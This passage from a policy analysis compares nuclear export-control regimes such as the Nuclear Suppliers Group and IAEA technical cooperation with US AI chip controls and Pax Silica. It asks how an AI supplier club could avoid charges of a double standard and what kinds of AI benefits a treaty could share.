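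In 2011 the members tightened the rules for enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs as well as reactor fuel. They made an additional protocol a condition of supply. This voluntary agreement gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can look for activities a government has not declared. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997, after the discovery of secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea. Maletta and colleagues report that 182 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement at the end of 2024, and 142 of them also had an additional protocol in force. The other 40 met the treaty's requirement but not the suppliers'.

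The technical case for requiring the protocol is strong. Without it, the IAEA can check the material a state has declared but cannot confirm that the state has no other material, and exporters fear an undeclared enrichment plant most. But the movement is correct that the treaty does not require the protocol. Egypt told the UN in 2022 that it rejected any attempt to make the protocol a condition of peaceful cooperation. Brazil has called the protocol an unnecessary burden on states without nuclear weapons, especially while the nuclear powers do too little to disarm.

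Brazil also benefited from an alternative in the 2011 guidelines, which allow for a regional system of accounting and control approved by the IAEA's board. Maletta and colleagues read this as a reference to the joint inspections that Argentina and Brazil carry out with the IAEA. Both countries belong to the NSG, and either could have blocked a text that left them out. Egypt is not a member and has no similar regional system. The alternative may well be sound for inspection purposes, but an excluded state can see that the suppliers accommodated their own members' objections.

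### The votes in the General Assembly

China belongs to the NSG, yet it has taken the excluded states' complaint to the UN General Assembly three times. Its resolutions on "peaceful uses" passed by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions in 2021, by 94 to 53 with 28 abstentions in 2022, and by 105 to 53 with 24 abstentions in 2024. These resolutions are not binding, but the votes show where governments stand.

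The opposition stayed the same size. Nineteen more states voted in 2024 than in 2021, and abstentions fell by eight, so much of the gain in support probably came from governments that had not voted in 2021. China worked for this support, and the joint declaration from its 2024 summit with 53 African countries committed the signatories to back the resolution.

Between 2021 and 2024 the Assembly criticized export restrictions more harshly but asked less of the supplier clubs. In 2021 and 2022 it noted that undue restrictions "persist". In 2024 it called them "increasing", mentioned unilateral measures that break international law, and objected to attempts to impose these through non-proliferation arrangements. But in 2022 it wanted the clubs to be "open to participation by all states", and in 2024 it asked only that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates".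 In 2022 China proposed that the Assembly negotiate a universal framework and set up a group to work on it. In 2024 the only new step it suggested was "formulating guiding principles as appropriate".

In *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), the UN General Assembly mainly asks states not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". An NSG member could vote for that without changing its export controls, because it believes they are compatible with its obligations.

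The same document records each country's vote on the text in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee approved the resolution as a whole by 102 votes to 53, but the paragraph criticising restrictions got only 87 votes. Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates abstained on that paragraph and then voted for the resolution. India voted against the paragraph and abstained on the whole resolution, while Barbados abstained on both. All five countries covered by the US chip rule of November 2026 voted for the resolution.

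Maletta and colleagues report that several governments and commentators think China's main aim is to discredit American controls on semiconductors and other advanced technology. The *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the aim as protecting every country's right to peaceful technology while advancing non-proliferation. China may have both motives. Its grievance about chips does not explain why Egypt objects to the additional protocol. The NSG's own members are divided. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa voted with China for all three resolutions. Brazil moved from abstaining in 2022 to voting in favour in 2024, while Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against.

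The 2024 resolution skipped 2025 and put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026, so any fourth vote would take place in the current session.

The treaty's review conference in May 2026 gave the movement no answer either. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not submit the draft final document to the parties because he saw that they would not agree. He said that "a very important reason" was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping wording against Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

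Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes a deadlock over this single regional issue, though Viet said other sections had also caused difficulty. The conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, so the parties' last agreed wording on export guidelines dates from 2010. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still listed peaceful uses among the issues dividing the treaty's parties.

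### The suppliers' reply and its evidence

In a presentation at the review conference on 15 May, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) said it aims to allow "the maximum amount of legitimate nuclear and dual-use commerce" and apply "a common, non-discriminatory standard". It argued that export controls and safeguards do different jobs, since inspectors verify that declared material stays in peaceful use, while export controls keep goods from people who would use them for something else. The Iraqi case supports this argument. The exemption for India is harder to reconcile with the group's claim to a common standard.

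Suppliers also point to existing nuclear cooperation. The United States has 25 cooperation agreements covering 49 countries. The IAEA runs a technical cooperation programme that supports work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and the search for water. The movement values the programme and wants a larger and more predictable budget for it. But it also claims that states have a right to buy enrichment plants, and grants for equipment such as radiotherapy machines do not settle that claim.

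The NSG's main evidence on refusals is its own account, in a 2022 document that Argentina, then the chair, sent to the IAEA. The group stated that "few NPT parties have been refused items" on its lists, and that almost all refusals had concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is plausible, since many parties never try to buy such goods and the 1992 condition is aimed mainly at non-parties. But Maletta and colleagues note that the NSG does not collect or publish data on the licences its members grant and refuse, so an excluded state cannot check the claim.

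The European Union reports that its members refused 813 export licences for dual-use goods in 2022, worth 0.04 per cent of the value of all goods exported outside the EU. The percentage is small partly because the total includes cars, wine and medicines, which hardly ever need such a licence. If controlled goods made up, say, 2 per cent of those exports, the same refusals would amount to 2 per cent of controlled trade. The refusals also cover everything on the EU's dual-use list, from chemicals to electronics, and the EU does not break them down by category, so the figure does not show how many nuclear sales the members stopped.

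Maletta and colleagues also cite several studies of why civil nuclear power programmes succeed or fail, one of them covering 166 countries. In these studies, the outcomes depend mostly on domestic politics, money and shocks such as reactor accidents, and export controls play little part. This is the best evidence on the suppliers' side, because reactors are expensive and many governments have given up on them for reasons unrelated to the NSG. But the studies may not have tested the effect of export controls. The NSG applies the same basic conditions to nearly every buyer, so comparing countries would reveal little about that effect. The studies also concern power stations, whereas some of the sharpest disputes are about fuel-cycle technology.

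These figures leave out sales that nobody attempted. A ministry that expects a refusal may drop its plan before any company applies for a licence, and a company may turn down an order from a country that its lawyers consider risky. In either case there is no refusal to record. A licence that takes three years to arrive counts as an approval, even if the university that ordered the equipment has lost its funding by then. So does a licence whose buyer accepted a condition it thinks unlawful in order to get the goods. The value of a refused item may also be small compared with that of the project that stops without it.

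The movement's May statement and safeguards paper cite no refused sales and give no examples of delay. On the available evidence, outright refusals of nuclear goods to parties in good standing are probably uncommon, and no one has shown how much trade the controls discourage or delay. But the objections to unequal terms and to rules made by others do not depend on the number of refusals. A state that never wanted a reactor, for example, could still resent the exemption for India.

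Maletta and colleagues also defend the NSG by arguing that it takes no collective decisions on licences and bans no country, so much of the criticism should go to the individual governments that refuse sales. This argument is fair when a government refuses for its own political reasons. It is less convincing when the refusal follows from a condition the members adopted together, or when other members have learned of one government's refusal through the group.

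### What an AI club would have to answer

An AI club that kept its rules technical and refused few buyers would still face most of these complaints. Excluded states would ask why a few exporters had written rules for everyone. The NSG's answer, that its lists are good and free for all to use, has not satisfied the Non-Aligned Movement.

A state that had accepted the treaty's inspections would also object if exporters demanded more than the treaty requires. Suppose the treaty requires access to declared data centres, and a club later decides to sell only to states that also let inspectors search for undeclared ones. The club might have excellent reasons, as the NSG did after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, but the buyer would still want to know whether the treaty's parties had agreed to the extra condition or only the sellers had. It would also want to know whether a club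 member with the same objection had obtained an alternative for itself.

Exemptions would be a particular danger for an AI supplier club, because some of the exporters' richest buyers and closest allies might never join the treaty. If they could buy chips on easier terms than a small treaty member with inspectors in its data centres, that member would have accepted obligations for a benefit that others got without them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption for India is still a grievance eighteen years later, though it covered only one country.

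The club would need to decide who judges a buyer, since officials will sometimes suspect a buyer that has passed inspection. It would also have to decide what the promised benefits include. The movement claims a right to the full nuclear fuel cycle as well as to electricity. By the same reasoning, a government could claim a right to make advanced chips or train its own models, even though the exporters had meant only to let it use theirs.

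Finally, buyers would suspect that the club's safety rules protected its members' sales or technological lead. Maletta and colleagues report that China already argues that the United States uses export controls as a tool of geopolitical competition. To answer that suspicion, an AI club would need better figures than the NSG has on how many applications its members received from treaty parties, how many they refused and how long they took to decide the rest.

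## Why AI chip controls already draw the charge of a double standard

The United States has already given buyers reason to suspect a double standard. It controls AI chips through its own export law, without a club or an AI treaty, and since 2022 it has repeatedly changed which countries may buy them. Strictly speaking, only states with the same status under a treaty can face a double standard. But governments can already compare how American officials have treated allies, rivals and foreign companies, and they would bring those comparisons to any negotiation.

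### Country lists before 2025

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, began requiring a licence for the most powerful AI chips bound for China and said it would normally refuse applications. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including the processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia.

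A year later the bureau extended the requirement to more than forty other countries, mainly to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them. It combined three existing country groups, which reflect national security concerns, missile technology and US arms embargoes, and removed the states that also belonged to two groups of closer partners. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the resulting list, which begins with Afghanistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Bahrain. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, but it was included because of older worries about missiles that have little to do with how a Bahraini data centre would use GPUs.

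### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, according to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). It was also the first export rule to control the weights of the most advanced models that developers keep private. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of it.

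The AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists 18 exempt allies, about 120 countries with caps on chip purchases, and a group of adversaries that could buy no chips.

| Tier | Examples | What buyers could get |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No national cap |
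| Middle | Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Singapore, Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement with Washington |
| Adversaries | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | None |

The chip counts are in units of Nvidia's H100, a leading processor of 2023. Buyers in the middle tier could also order up to about 1,700 chips a year without counting against their country's cap, and data centre operators could apply for larger allowances if they met security standards. The imaginary island's two thousand chips, if they were H100s, would have exceeded the small-order limit by about 300 but used 4 per cent of its national cap.

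A national cap limits a build-up of chips that officials could miss by judging orders one at a time. But the bureau gave every middle-tier country the same cap regardless of population. The cap would have allowed India one chip for every 28,000 people and Malta one for every 11.

The boundary between the tiers was harder to justify. The bureau chose allies it thought protected technology well and shared American security interests. Poland and Germany both belong to the European Union, NATO and all four main export control groups, yet only Poland had a cap. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods move between all of them without customs checks. The European Commission quickly objected. Poland's enforcement may have been weaker than Germany's, but the bureau published no standard a government could meet to move up. The security agreement with Washington would only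 have doubled Poland's cap.

The rules also treated companies unequally. An operator headquartered in the United States or an allied country could seek a single approval for data centres around the world, provided that it kept at least three quarters of its AI compute in those countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other one. A Malaysian or Brazilian operator had to apply country by country. Two neighbouring data centres in Kuala Lumpur could therefore come under different rules because their operators were based in different countries.

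The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have placed new burdens on companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Exporting governments seldom concede an excluded state's complaint so plainly. But the announcement also gave maintaining "global AI dominance" as an aim, and a government reading it could conclude that Washington had changed its sales strategy more than its view of fairness.

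The bureau promised a replacement, but the measures that followed were piecemeal. A 2026 draft would have set tiers of review, with closer scrutiny of larger orders, but it did not take effect. Such a rule would treat Polish and German buyers alike and focus officials' attention where the danger of a large training run is greatest. It would also need a way to detect one buyer placing many small orders under different names. In November 2026 the Commerce Department went back to naming countries in its licence rule for Singapore, Malaysia and three others.

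### The H200 sales

The Diffusion Rule would have barred chip sales to China completely, but the United States has since opened a way for China to buy some advanced chips. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is older and weaker than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States still controls, but it is useful for training models. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming it would refuse exports of the H200 and similar chips and began reviewing them case by case.

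The bureau required that sales not reduce the supply available to American customers, and that shipments to China and Macau not exceed half the number of chips that US customers bought for domestic use. Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government also put a 25 per cent tariff on H200s that entered the country on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan and they enter the United States for testing, so customs can collect the tariff on import. Nvidia had already agreed in 2025 to give the government 15 per cent of its Chinese revenue from the H20, a weaker chip.

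It is unclear how many chips China has received. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior US export control official, told Congress in July that very few had reached the mainland or Hong Kong. In August, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) put deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent at about 10,000 each. The US allowed many more. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could apparently have up to 100,000, although most had to stay outside the mainland. With ten approved companies, that would allow about a million.

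By the autumn about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. China wants its companies to rely less on American technology. Several Chinese companies had received about 10,000 chips each, so known deliveries to the mainland total tens of thousands.

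The size of the stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported selling Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even at $20,000 a chip, which is probably low, that would pay for only 120,000. The rest may have been sold in other quarters or in deals that Nvidia has not booked, or the unnamed sources may be wrong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

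If the stockpile figure is right, the United States let twelve times as many chips reach Hong Kong as the Diffusion Rule would have let Poland import over three years without a special agreement. The comparison is fair on processing speed, which is the same for the H200 and the H100. But it sets one administration's decision against another's abandoned plan, so it does not prove that officials ever applied both standards at once.

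If an H200 in a Chinese data centre threatens American security, charging a tariff on it does not make it less dangerous, and if the chip is not a threat, the government needs some other reason to require a licence. The revenue could improve security if it paid for inspectors or for tracking the chips, but nothing in the reported terms reserves it for that. The government also collects more when officials approve more applications, and outsiders cannot tell whether the revenue influences their decisions.

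Defenders of the sales have better arguments than the payment. Kessler argued in January that the H200 is no longer the best chip and that controls should loosen as technology ages. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia's lobbying for the change, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Both arguments could justify selling the chips without a tariff. But Huang's argument is commercial, and governments that were refused chips on security grounds are likely to remember that Kessler also said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

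### Pax Silica and its trusted partners

Some countries have sought a closer relationship with Washington through Pax Silica, a partnership that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy through chip making to data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Paraguay joined in October, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica* (2026). Other counts differ by one or two, partly because some include Taiwan, which has taken part without signing.

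The *Pax Silica Declaration* sets out political intentions about investment, infrastructure and dependence on unreliable suppliers. Signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. One sentence supports cooperation in enforcing each country's "respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology. The text lacks a control list, a licensing standard and a no-undercut rule, so Pax Silica is a supply partnership and not yet a supplier club. Signing it also does not remove American controls. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which have all signed, were among the countries for which the United States required chip licences in 2023.

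In November 2026 ten countries moved closer to forming a club by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out a common understanding of the technologies and infrastructure they should protect. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) lists the signatories as the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They planned five working groups, including one on security and resilience. That work could lead to a shared control list. But the declaration imposes no direct new restrictions on China, according to Sky News Arabia's *درع دولي لتقنيات المستقبل.. ما هو "إعلان سان فرانسيسكو"؟*. The same article reports that the Chinese foreign ministry objects to closed and exclusive blocs in AI.

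Outsiders cannot easily tell how a country becomes trusted. CEPA's *Pax Silica*, from early 2026, found the partnership's criteria for participants unclear and its commitments vague. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics also question the absence of Canada and Mexico, though he considers the partnership the best-placed group of its kind.

Paraguay's case suggests what members offer each other. The country has cheap hydroelectric power and some critical minerals, and it joined as an American company, Crusoe Energy, agreed to build a data centre there with a local partner. President Santiago Peña said Paraguay would start producing technology instead of merely consuming it. This could be a good bargain for Paraguay, but an access clause would give a state its share even if it had no minerals or spare electricity to offer.

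### Where the compute is

Poorer states enter these arrangements with very little compute of their own. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gathered public reports on about 500 large AI systems and totalled their processing speed by country. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total and China about 15 per cent, leaving roughly a tenth for all other countries combined. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and omits systems that companies and governments keep secret, so the exact shares are uncertain, especially for China.

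In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins recorded which GPUs, if any, the largest cloud companies offered for rent in each of their data centre regions. Some countries hosted chips suited to training new models, others had only chips better suited to running finished ones, and most had neither. The method misses private systems but shows what an ordinary customer could rent within a country's borders.

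Both methods count chips by location, so they can overstate or understate a country's access to compute. An American company's data centre in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's total, even if its customers are elsewhere and the US government decides which chips go into it. A Kenyan university with no GPUs nearby can rent them in Europe, but those GPUs don't count towards Kenya's total. For a treaty, the useful figure would be how much compute a country's own institutions can use, which neither study measures.

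Export controls did not necessarily cause this gap. Companies decide where to build data centres largely by where they can find cheap electricity, capital and customers, and most countries without AI data centres have never been refused a chip. Those countries would still start far behind under any cap that is the same for everyone.

### Security reasons and commercial ones

The security case is strongest for controls on China. Its armed forces draw on the work of civilian technology companies, so chips sold to a cloud provider may serve a weapons programme without crossing another border. Diversion is also a problem. CNA reports that small quantities of H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries, and that sellers there were offering servers with the controlled Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan each. These offers are evidence of a grey market but don't show its size.

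Controls on third countries can be a reasonable answer to chip smuggling, since smugglers will choose a port with weak checks whatever its government intends. Remote use makes the problem worse, because a Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia without moving any of them. Poor security at a data centre could also let a thief copy the model weights stored there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the Diffusion Rule included security standards for this reason.

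These arguments support inspecting buildings and checking customers. They do less to explain why the exporter should want its own companies to dominate the market, an aim American officials have stated openly. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica at the State Department, said in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* that the United States must ensure "American-led systems are the global default". On the day it withdrew the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. The warning had a legal basis, since Huawei may have had the chips made in breach of American controls. But a government that had just waited months for a licence from Washington would have found it hard to tell whether the warning was legal advice or an attempt to promote American chips.

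In December 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). She spoke as eight large European companies pledged to work together on AI. Among other projects, the French developer Mistral and ASML plan to build European computing capacity. That may be good for Europe, but a club would lose some of its control over the market if members came to distrust its largest exporter and built substitutes.

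### Three tests for a double standard

A government that suspects unfair treatment needs a way to tell a justified refusal from favouritism, and exporters need a way to answer the charge. The American record suggests three tests.

One test for a double standard is whether similar buyers get the same decision. An assessor would compare the decisions on two buyers that match on everything the control is meant to address, such as the use of the chips, the security of the building and the country's record on smuggling. Poland and Germany are a reasonable pair under the Diffusion Rule, and Poland's cap looks unjustified unless officials had unpublished evidence about Polish enforcement. The November 2026 rule provides another pair because it exempts companies with American headquarters. An American operator in Malaysia can therefore install chips that a Malaysian company needs a licence to buy.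 Washington could reply that it can audit and prosecute American companies more easily, which is a real difference in risk. That reply would be stronger if the Malaysian company could get the same exemption by accepting the same audits.

Exporters should also face the limits they set for others. American export law does not govern a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas, so the Diffusion Rule's security standards for foreign operators did not apply there. The exporter can argue that its police and courts already protect its own territory. That argument is convincing for smuggling but much less so for the theft of model weights, since a stolen file is equally dangerous whether the thief copied it in Texas or Jakarta. The Non-Aligned Movement makes a similar complaint about nuclear-weapon states that ask other countries to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. A club could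 answer the complaint by inspecting its members' largest data centres to the same standard as its customers'.

Finally, an assessor would ask whether a payment or an alliance changed a security decision. A buyer that spends more on guards and monitoring makes diversion less likely, but a buyer that pays a tariff does not, so the H200 sales fail this part of the test. Alliances are harder to judge, because a close partner may really be safer to supply if its customs officers share intelligence and its courts will extradite a smuggler. The assessor then has to compare it with a country outside the alliance that offers the same cooperation. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but the November rule still applied to it, which is some evidence that Washington put the risk of diversion ahead of the alliance in that case. The evidence would be stronger if Brazil or Indonesia, which are outside Pax Silica,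 could see what Singapore would have to do to get the requirement lifted, and could get theirs lifted by doing the same.

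## What a treaty could share and what each kind of access puts at risk

American officials have concentrated on chips partly because customs officers can stop a chip at a border. A treaty could promise things other than chips. The imaginary island may not need two thousand GPUs if a foreign company will run the weather model for it, and a government that refused to license the GPUs might let the company sell the forecasts. The exporter would run less risk, but the island would have to trust the company and the company's government to keep the forecasts coming.

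*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, groups what governments and companies could share into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and part of the money that AI earns. Members of a supplier club would also want to know how much control they would keep after delivery, which varies widely within each group.

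### From finished services to chip factories

The supplier keeps the most control when it provides a finished service, because it runs the model itself and hands over only the result, such as a storm forecast or a reading of a hospital scan. Nobody can turn a forecast into a cyberattack, so there is little to divert. The buyer takes the larger risk, because a hospital must send its patients' scans abroad and the supplier can stop the service within a day. Dennis and colleagues think governments could start funding narrow applications like these immediately. But the supplier chooses which problems to work on, and a company in California has little reason to study a crop disease that affects three islands.

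Customers who reach a model over the internet can build their own services with it. Their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API) to the model, which runs on the developer's servers. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can look for abuse, limit how far customers modify the model and close accounts. Customers could still pass their logins to a hacking group or train a rival model on the answers.

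Developers already vary this access according to risk. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, as its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

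A treaty could use similar tiers, with general functions for every party and the strongest cyber functions for vetted teams that defend hospitals and power grids. At present the company chooses the users. A party that relied on promised access to a model might discover, during an attack on its grid, that the promise did not cover the functions it needed. The treaty would therefore have to specify the tier and how a user could qualify for a higher one.

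Price can also limit access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues calculate was at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country. Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as many software companies do, but customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price.

A recipient that rents compute has more freedom, because it can train its own models and run any others it can get. The supplier still owns the chips and can end the lease. The main danger is that a customer resells its computing time or trains an undeclared model. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could sort customers' jobs by type to check that nobody is using shared compute to train a high-risk model. Chip export controls would not normally cover rentals, so a club would need a separate rule on remote use to cover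 them.

A treaty could also place a data centre in the recipient's country under agreed custody. An outside operator would own the chips, local institutions would use them, and inspectors would count the hardware and check the usage records. Patient data could stay in the country. Inspectors would notice missing chips, but they would also have to find out who was using the remaining ones remotely. If a new government seized the site, the supplier's only response would be to stop sending parts and software updates.

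A supplier that sells chips outright loses nearly all control over them. The buyer can move, lend or resell them, and the seller keeps influence only through repairs, updates and future orders. Engineers may eventually build usage controls into the chips, though Dennis and colleagues say this needs much more research.

Sharing model weights is worse for the supplier, because no one can recall the file. The recipient still needs enough compute to run the model, but it can retrain the model to answer requests that the developer had trained it to refuse. A club would probably control only unpublished weights, and promising to share weights that anyone can already download would add nothing.

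Chip-making equipment would give a country the most independence, but only after years of investment. The manufacturers would keep some control, because the most advanced machines need regular servicing and parts. Several exporting countries, including the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, already restrict sales. Dennis and colleagues think developing countries have better prospects in packaging chips or running data centres, which require less capital and expertise.

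Money is the most flexible benefit, because the recipient can spend it on chips, subscriptions or clean water. The club would not control the payment, but it would control some purchases, because a recipient could not buy a GPU that every exporter refuses to license.

Training, by contrast, has the advantage that a supplier cannot take back what people have learned, though those people may leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. Training a country's licensing officials mainly serves the exporters' wish to prevent diversion, unlike training its engineers and doctors to use AI.

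| Benefit | What the recipient can do | What could go astray | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Do the club's controls apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished services | Use the results | Little, apart from the recipient's own data | At once | Rarely |
| Model access over the internet | Build services on the model | Logins, or the model's abilities through imitation | At once | Not through chip controls |
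| Rented remote compute | Train and run models | Computing time | Quickly | Only with a rule on remote use |
| Local data centre under custody | Train and run models with data kept at home | Computing time, stored weights, or the whole site after a seizure | Partly, through updates and parts | Yes, when chips enter |
| Chips sold outright | Use, move or resell them | The chips | No, except future support | Yes, for each sale |
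| Model weights | Run, change and copy the model | Any number of copies | No | If unpublished and on the list |
| Chip-making equipment | Make chips, after years of work | Know-how, and chips that no exporter has licensed | Slowly, through servicing and parts | Yes, if listed |
| Money | Buy whatever sellers may supply | Funds, through corruption | Future payments only | To some purchases |
| Training | Adapt and build systems | Skills, when people use them elsewhere | No | Only to sensitive know-how |

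Most of these benefits depend on good electricity and internet connections. Only 37 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite. Cables and cellular towers are among the safest things a treaty could share. Without them, free access to a model would mostly help people in cities.

Exporters will prefer to promise benefits they can withdraw. If a treaty promised only "the benefits of AI", an exporter could sell subscriptions to a state that had asked for chips and claim to have kept its promise.

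### Proposals for sharing the benefits

Researchers have proposed several ways to share AI internationally, but they have mostly focused more on who would take part than on what each country would receive.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, whose members would pool money, acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom commercial developers serve badly. It would work with leading companies, local businesses and governments to find out what people needed, and would mainly provide applications and affordable model access. Companies may limit API access to stop others from imitating their models, and the Collaborative could help useful projects affected by those limits. The paper also describes a more speculative role, in which a large and legitimate Collaborative would give states access to powerful AI and reduce the rivalry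 between them.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint research body, created by treaty, that would develop advanced AI and distribute the benefits equitably among its member states. The body would select its researchers partly through security checks. A small state would gain some influence over the research, but the paper does not specify whether that state would receive services, compute or money.

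Governments could also use shared benefits to attract parties to a safety treaty, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). One proposal it covers, from Robert Trager and colleagues, would certify states that met agreed standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so the treaty's members would operate the export controls. Belfield's proposal could leave the largest training runs to a project run by the United States and its allies, so a state that qualified for chips might still have no part in building the leading models.

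Dennis and colleagues make a more modest proposal for the near term, which is that governments fund digital infrastructure and applications for health, farming and education, and create a forum to negotiate anything more ambitious. They also describe a way to share money, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Companies might agree to this more readily before they earn such profits, but poor countries would receive nothing until a company's profits passed that threshold. A public fund that bought shares in AI companies could pay out earlier, if its investments did well.

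These plans mostly offer benefits as a reward for joining. The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue instead in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to create it. In their view an opportunity to benefit is not enough, so a right to apply for a chip licence would not satisfy that entitlement. The two approaches conflict when a government refuses to join the treaty, because its citizens would lose the benefits under the first but still be entitled to them under the second.

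Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that their human rights argument weakens once people's basic needs are met, and that AI may not yet be necessary for meeting those needs in most cases. It therefore supports the island's claim to storm forecasts and scan readings much more strongly than a claim to train leading models. A treaty could reasonably offer some life-saving services to every country while reserving chips and compute for its parties.

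### How the IAEA shares nuclear technology

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme gives governments expert advice, fellowships, training and equipment for peaceful nuclear projects. Its rules, *The Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979), forbid the agency from attaching political, economic or military conditions to this help that its founding statute does not allow, and give priority to developing countries.

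A project begins when a government tells the IAEA what it wants and why. Under the 1979 timetable, requests were due by 31 December. Over the next year, staff settled priorities with each government and a committee of the agency's governing board reviewed the proposals. Work could begin in January, a year after the deadline, and the board formally approved the proposals that February. The board could keep up to 2.5 per cent of the funds for late requests from developing countries, of up to $25,000 each.

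Staff also check every request for equipment or expert services to see whether it concerns one of four sensitive areas:

- uranium enrichment;
- reprocessing of spent fuel;
- production of heavy water;
- handling of plutonium, including making fuel from it.

If it does, they ask whether the agency's help would make a "substantial contribution" to the project. There is no numerical threshold, so they consider what information the agency would pass on, how important the equipment is, and the kind and scale of project it would serve.

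If the contribution is substantial, the project must be under safeguards, and a state without a suitable safeguards agreement must conclude one before the help arrives. If the government and the staff disagree, the board decides. Published information, conferences and training courses are exempt. Fellowships are normally exempt too, but staff must inform the board if a country's fellowships together amount to a substantial contribution in a sensitive area.

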